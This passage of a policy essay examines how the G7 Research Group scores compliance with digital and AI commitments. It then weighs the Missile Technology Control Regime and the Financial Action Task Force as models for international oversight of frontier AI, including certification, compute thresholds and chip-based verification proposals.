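| Digital and AI, Kananaskis 2025 | 91% | 84% |

The 74 percent in the first row covers 22 commitments on digital subjects, some dating back to 2000, according to Scott. It is slightly below the G7's average of 78 percent for all subjects. The United Kingdom scores highest, at 90 percent, and Italy lowest, at 51. However, Scott's yearly scores do not fit her overall average. She gives 100 percent for 2000, 97 for 2023, 94 for 2024 and 75 for 2018, and her lowest score for any year is 72. Even if all the remaining commitments had scored 72 percent, the average would be above 75, so the 74 percent is best treated as approximate.

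The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) lists each member's scores, so the Kananaskis figure can be checked. Analysts assessed eight members on six digital commitments, which gives 48 scores. Thirty-nine were +1 (full compliance), nine were 0 (partial compliance) and none was −1, for an average of +0.81. The United States got four scores of +1 and two of 0, which works out at 83 percent, so Kirton's 84 probably comes from rounding twice.

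Leaders made 70 digital commitments at Kananaskis, and analysts assessed six of them. Only two were specifically about AI: helping small firms adopt it and using it in energy systems. Three concerned quantum technology, and one was about closing digital divides with poorer countries. None dealt with the risks of frontier models, a subject that *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) found mostly absent from the summit. The 91 percent therefore doesn't indicate whether members would keep a promise to test or restrict such models.

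### How one AI promise was scored

At the 2024 Apulia summit, the leaders said they would try to "ensure" that AI makes working life more inclusive and gives people equal chances. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gave seven members +1 and France 0 on this commitment, for an average of +0.88, or 94 percent.

Analysts sorted each government's actions into strong and weak ones. Strong actions included retraining workers, funding research on how AI will change jobs and teaching AI in schools. Attending a meeting, consulting trade unions or expressing support counted as weak.

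| Score | What a member had to do |
|---|---|
| +1 | At least four strong actions |
| 0 | One to three strong actions, or several weak ones |
| −1 | No strong action and fewer than four weak ones, action against the promise, or promoting AI at work without any step towards inclusion |

The analysts defined "ensure" as making something certain to happen, but they counted government programmes, not results. A government with four training schemes could get full marks even if older workers or people in rural areas found it harder to get jobs than before.

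A G7 member could score −1 for cancelling a relevant programme. During the period assessed, President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI, which had required agencies to develop protections for workers. The United States still scored +1, so the analysts either found enough other actions or did not regard this as a cancellation.

### What a high score proves

Vague promises are easier to keep. All eight members got full marks at Kananaskis for "taking actions that support biological diversity and restore nature", which almost any conservation programme would satisfy. The lowest score, 31 percent, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets with a set of minimum criteria, which no member fully kept. But a promise to foster a "common understanding" of how governments threaten dissidents abroad scored only 56 percent, even though it was also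 vague.

Promises to continue existing work are even easier to keep. The leaders promised to "sustain" investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI, and members that already had such programmes could comply by keeping them running. That commitment scored 88 percent, with Japan and the United States at 0.

The scores also depend on what governments publish. A member gets −1 if analysts search thoroughly and find nothing, so a government that privately shares a useful warning may score lower than one that announces a modest scheme. Language could also affect the scores. Japan came last for Kananaskis with 65 percent, possibly because volunteers in Toronto missed documents that exist only in Japanese, though nobody has tested this explanation.

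The hardest problem is establishing whether a summit caused a government to act. The manual does not require analysts to show this, and even a promise fulfilled by chance "could constitute compliance". Governments are no stricter when they describe their own record. The Government of Canada's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap* lists Japan's AI Act among the steps members are taking to carry out the Kananaskis plan, but Japan's parliament passed that law in May 2025, a month before the leaders adopted the plan.

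The Toronto researchers acknowledge much of this. The Global Governance Program warns against assuming that a summit fully caused a government's action without tracing the decision in detail. Its rules exclude most actions taken before a summit, with exceptions for cases such as a treaty that a member has already ratified. The program also concedes that missing information probably lowers some members' scores.

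The group also replies that its scores measure governments against what they promised, not against what would solve the problem. It adds that some promises take more than a year to carry out, that breaking one may be wise if circumstances change, and that summits can also establish principles or produce private understandings that no score will capture. To judge ambition, the group separately grades summits against goals written beforehand, such as those in Goheen and Van Nieuwstadt's *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set* (2026).

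These are reasonable answers, but they leave little support for Kirton's "proven performer" claim. The scores are more useful for detecting change. According to the G7 Research Group, the American score for the Apulia commitments fell from 95 percent in the interim report to 75 percent in the final one. Trump returned to office between the two reports, so the method can detect a government's retreat from its commitments.

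The manual also lists more than 20 "compliance catalysts", features of a commitment that may help members carry it out. They include a deadline, a numerical target, money, a named organisation and a promise to review progress. The Evian passage on frontier AI names ministers and an expert group and involves financial institutions and companies, but it has none of the other catalysts. The missile regime and the Financial Action Task Force had much more support.

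### The Missile Technology Control Regime

In April 1987, the G7 governments announced common guidelines for exporting missiles and the parts needed to build them. They signed no treaty and created no secretariat, and each government still decides on its own export licences.

The guidelines work because they are specific about what to restrict. The strictest controls cover rockets and drones that can carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometres, a threshold chosen with nuclear warheads in mind. Members should nearly always refuse to export these, and never export the factories to make them. Members decide case by case whether to export items on a longer list, which covers engines, guidance equipment and materials. When one member refuses a sale, it informs the others so that a competitor does not take the order.

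The United States supplied the penalties through a 1990 law that required sanctions on foreign companies that traded in controlled missile technology, which gave firms outside the regime a reason to respect it. Argentina abandoned its Condor II missile, a project with Egyptian and Iraqi involvement, in the early 1990s and joined the regime in 1993. American diplomatic pressure and Argentina's own change of policy contributed, so the outcome cannot be credited to the guidelines alone.

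The regime grew to 35 members, but China is not one of them, and North Korea sold missiles to Iran, Pakistan and Syria. Export controls can delay a country that needs foreign parts, but they do much less once it can make the parts itself or finds a supplier who ignores the rules.

### How the Financial Action Task Force applied pressure

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at its Paris summit in July 1989 to combat the laundering of drug money. The first 16 members were the G7 countries, eight others and the European Commission. In April 1990 they published 40 recommendations, which told governments to make money laundering a crime and banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. The recommendations are not legally binding. The FATF turned them into pressure in stages:

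1. **Common standards.** Every member agreed to the same recommendations, so it was possible to compare their laws.
2. **Peer evaluation.** Experts from other countries study a government's laws, visit for about two weeks and question officials and bankers. They now rate the country on each recommendation and, separately, on 11 results, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers.
3. **Publication.** All the members debate the draft, and the FATF publishes the ratings.
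4. **A chance to improve.** A country with poor ratings usually gets a year to fix the worst problems.
5. **Public listing.** If it makes too little progress, it goes on the "grey list" with an action plan and deadlines. The "black list" is for the most serious cases, and members are asked to take countermeasures against those countries.
6. **A market response.** Banks make more checks on customers from listed countries, charge them more or turn them away.
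7. **Removal.** Experts visit again to confirm the reforms before the country comes off the list.

The members enforced the standards among themselves first. In 2000 they threatened to suspend Austria because its banks offered anonymous savings accounts, and Austria abolished the accounts. That June, they listed 15 non-members as uncooperative, including the Bahamas, Liechtenstein and Russia. Russia changed its laws, left the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003. China joined in 2007. More than 200 countries and territories have now committed to the standards, most of them through regional bodies that carry out similar evaluations.

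### What the lists achieved and what they cost

There is good evidence that listing changes laws. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries were more likely to make financing terrorism a crime. She attributes much of this to banks and investors, who treat the list as information about risk. The FATF itself reported in 2022 that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012.

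Listing can also be expensive. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that money flowing into a grey-listed country falls by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. Robert Kudrle (2009) had found no large or consistent effect from the blacklists of tax havens that international bodies issued around 2000. The results may differ because the studies covered different countries and years, but the 7.6 percent average should not be assumed to apply to every listed country.

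It is much less certain whether the rules reduce crime. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol estimated that the authorities recover less than 0.1 percent of criminal proceeds. The figure is rough because nobody knows how much criminals earn, but even a recovery rate ten times higher would be disappointing after three decades. Governments learned to pass the laws that evaluators graded them on, which was easier than catching launderers, so in 2013 the FATF began rating results as well as laws.

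The rules harmed innocent people. Banks found it cheaper to drop risky customers than to check them, and in 2013 Barclays moved to close the account of Dahabshiil, a company many Somalis abroad used to send money to their families. Some governments used the rules against critics. In 2020 Serbian officials asked banks for the records of dozens of journalists and civil society groups. The FATF began a project in 2021 to study these side effects.

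It also treats powerful countries more gently in practice. In 2016, evaluators gave the United States the lowest rating for knowing who really owns American companies, yet the country has never been on the grey list. Even if it had been listed, banks could hardly have stopped doing business with it.

### Which of these conditions AI has

| Condition | Missile regime | FATF | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
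|---|---|---|---|
| Something to count | Range and payload | Laws, prosecutions and bank supervision | Chips and computing power, but not dangerous abilities |
| American support | Strong, backed by sanctions | Strong | Opposed to new joint oversight bodies |
| Inspection | None; members share information | Visits by foreign experts | Mostly voluntary tests; legal powers in the EU |
| Cost of staying outside | Denied parts, possible sanctions | Harder and dearer banking | Possible loss of American models and chips, but no agreed standard to meet |

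An AI model is harder to control than a rocket engine, which a customs officer can measure. The model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, and its abilities may become clear only after months of use. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments should focus on AI chips, which are physical, countable and made by very few companies. Sara Hooker objects in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds* (2024) that a fixed compute threshold, like the EU's, will miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones.

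The FATF's reviews suggest a way around this problem. Its experts ask whether a government supervises its banks; they do not examine every payment. Reviewers could similarly ask whether a government requires AI models to be tested before release, has staff able to check the tests and receives incident reports. The Hiroshima reports cover only companies, so governments do not currently answer these questions in any G7 process.

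American support is the condition most obviously missing. In November 2026 the US government still refused even a high-level group without inspection powers. The United States made money laundering a crime in 1986, three years before the FATF was created, and then had good reason to want foreign banks under similar rules. It has no comparable federal law on frontier AI. If Congress passed one, American laboratories might start asking for the same requirements on foreign competitors, and the government's view of joint bodies could change.

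AI inspection is further along than inspection for money laundering was in 1989, because Britain tests AI models and the EU has powers over developers. But no foreign experts check whether these national and EU arrangements work.

Outsiders can also be put at a disadvantage, although nobody has tied that disadvantage to a common rule. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off access to leading models overnight. The FATF gives a country on its grey list a set of reforms that will get it off the list. France and Canada had no such option in June, because they had broken no rule and could do nothing to qualify for access.

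### Proposals to copy these models

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues make the most direct proposal. An international organisation would certify whether a country's AI regulation meets minimum standards, without licensing individual companies. Members would refuse to import goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and might refuse to sell those countries the hardware they need for AI. The plan borrows from the FATF and from the UN bodies that set standards for aviation and shipping.

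The certification scheme is attractive because certified countries would enforce it through their own trade laws. But the import ban would be hard to apply, because a customs officer cannot see whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. Restrictions on chips would be easier to enforce, and Dario Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would rely on them, much as the missile regime relies on denying parts. Neither the import ban nor chip restrictions would stop people from downloading an open-weight model published elsewhere.

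*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers an organisation that would set standards, help countries adopt them and possibly monitor compliance. The paper points out that AI may change too fast for such a body and that states need a reason to join. The speed problem is serious, because the Financial Action Task Force took 11 years to publish its first list of uncooperative countries, and money-laundering methods changed slowly compared with frontier models.

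*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes an inspection system in which specialised chips keep records of what they compute. Developers would declare their large training runs, and inspectors would check the records on a sample of chips against those declarations. This could let rivals verify a limit on training without handing over their models. Governments would have to track where the chips are, and manufacturers would have to build in secure record-keeping. The system would not catch a dangerous model trained on fewer chips than the rules cover.

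China is a problem for all these plans. The FATF could put pressure on small financial centres because they needed American and European banks more than the banks needed them. China has its own laboratories and is developing its own chips, so a listing would hurt it less and might persuade it to sponsor a rival standard. The FATF admitted large outsiders, while the missile regime kept China out and had to tolerate Chinese exports. An AI body on the FATF model would probably have to let Chinese experts evaluate American regulation and American experts evaluate Chinese regulation, which neither government has shown any interest in doing.

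Poorer countries object to being judged by standards they had no part in drafting. The G7 wrote the first money-laundering standards with a few partners, and other countries were later listed for failing to meet them. Many governments would resist the same arrangement for AI, especially if a bad rating could cut off their hospitals and schools from AI models. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to concentrate on richer countries and larger financial centres. An AI scheme could start with a similar focus, evaluating only countries that develop frontier models.

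Willing governments could begin peer evaluation without a list or penalties. The OECD has long experience with such reviews, and its staff already run the Hiroshima reporting framework. Britain, France, Canada and Japan could invite experts from one another's AI institutes to examine how they test models and handle incidents, then publish the findings. They would not need American permission to review their own institutes, but what those institutes can learn about American models would still depend on the US government and the companies.
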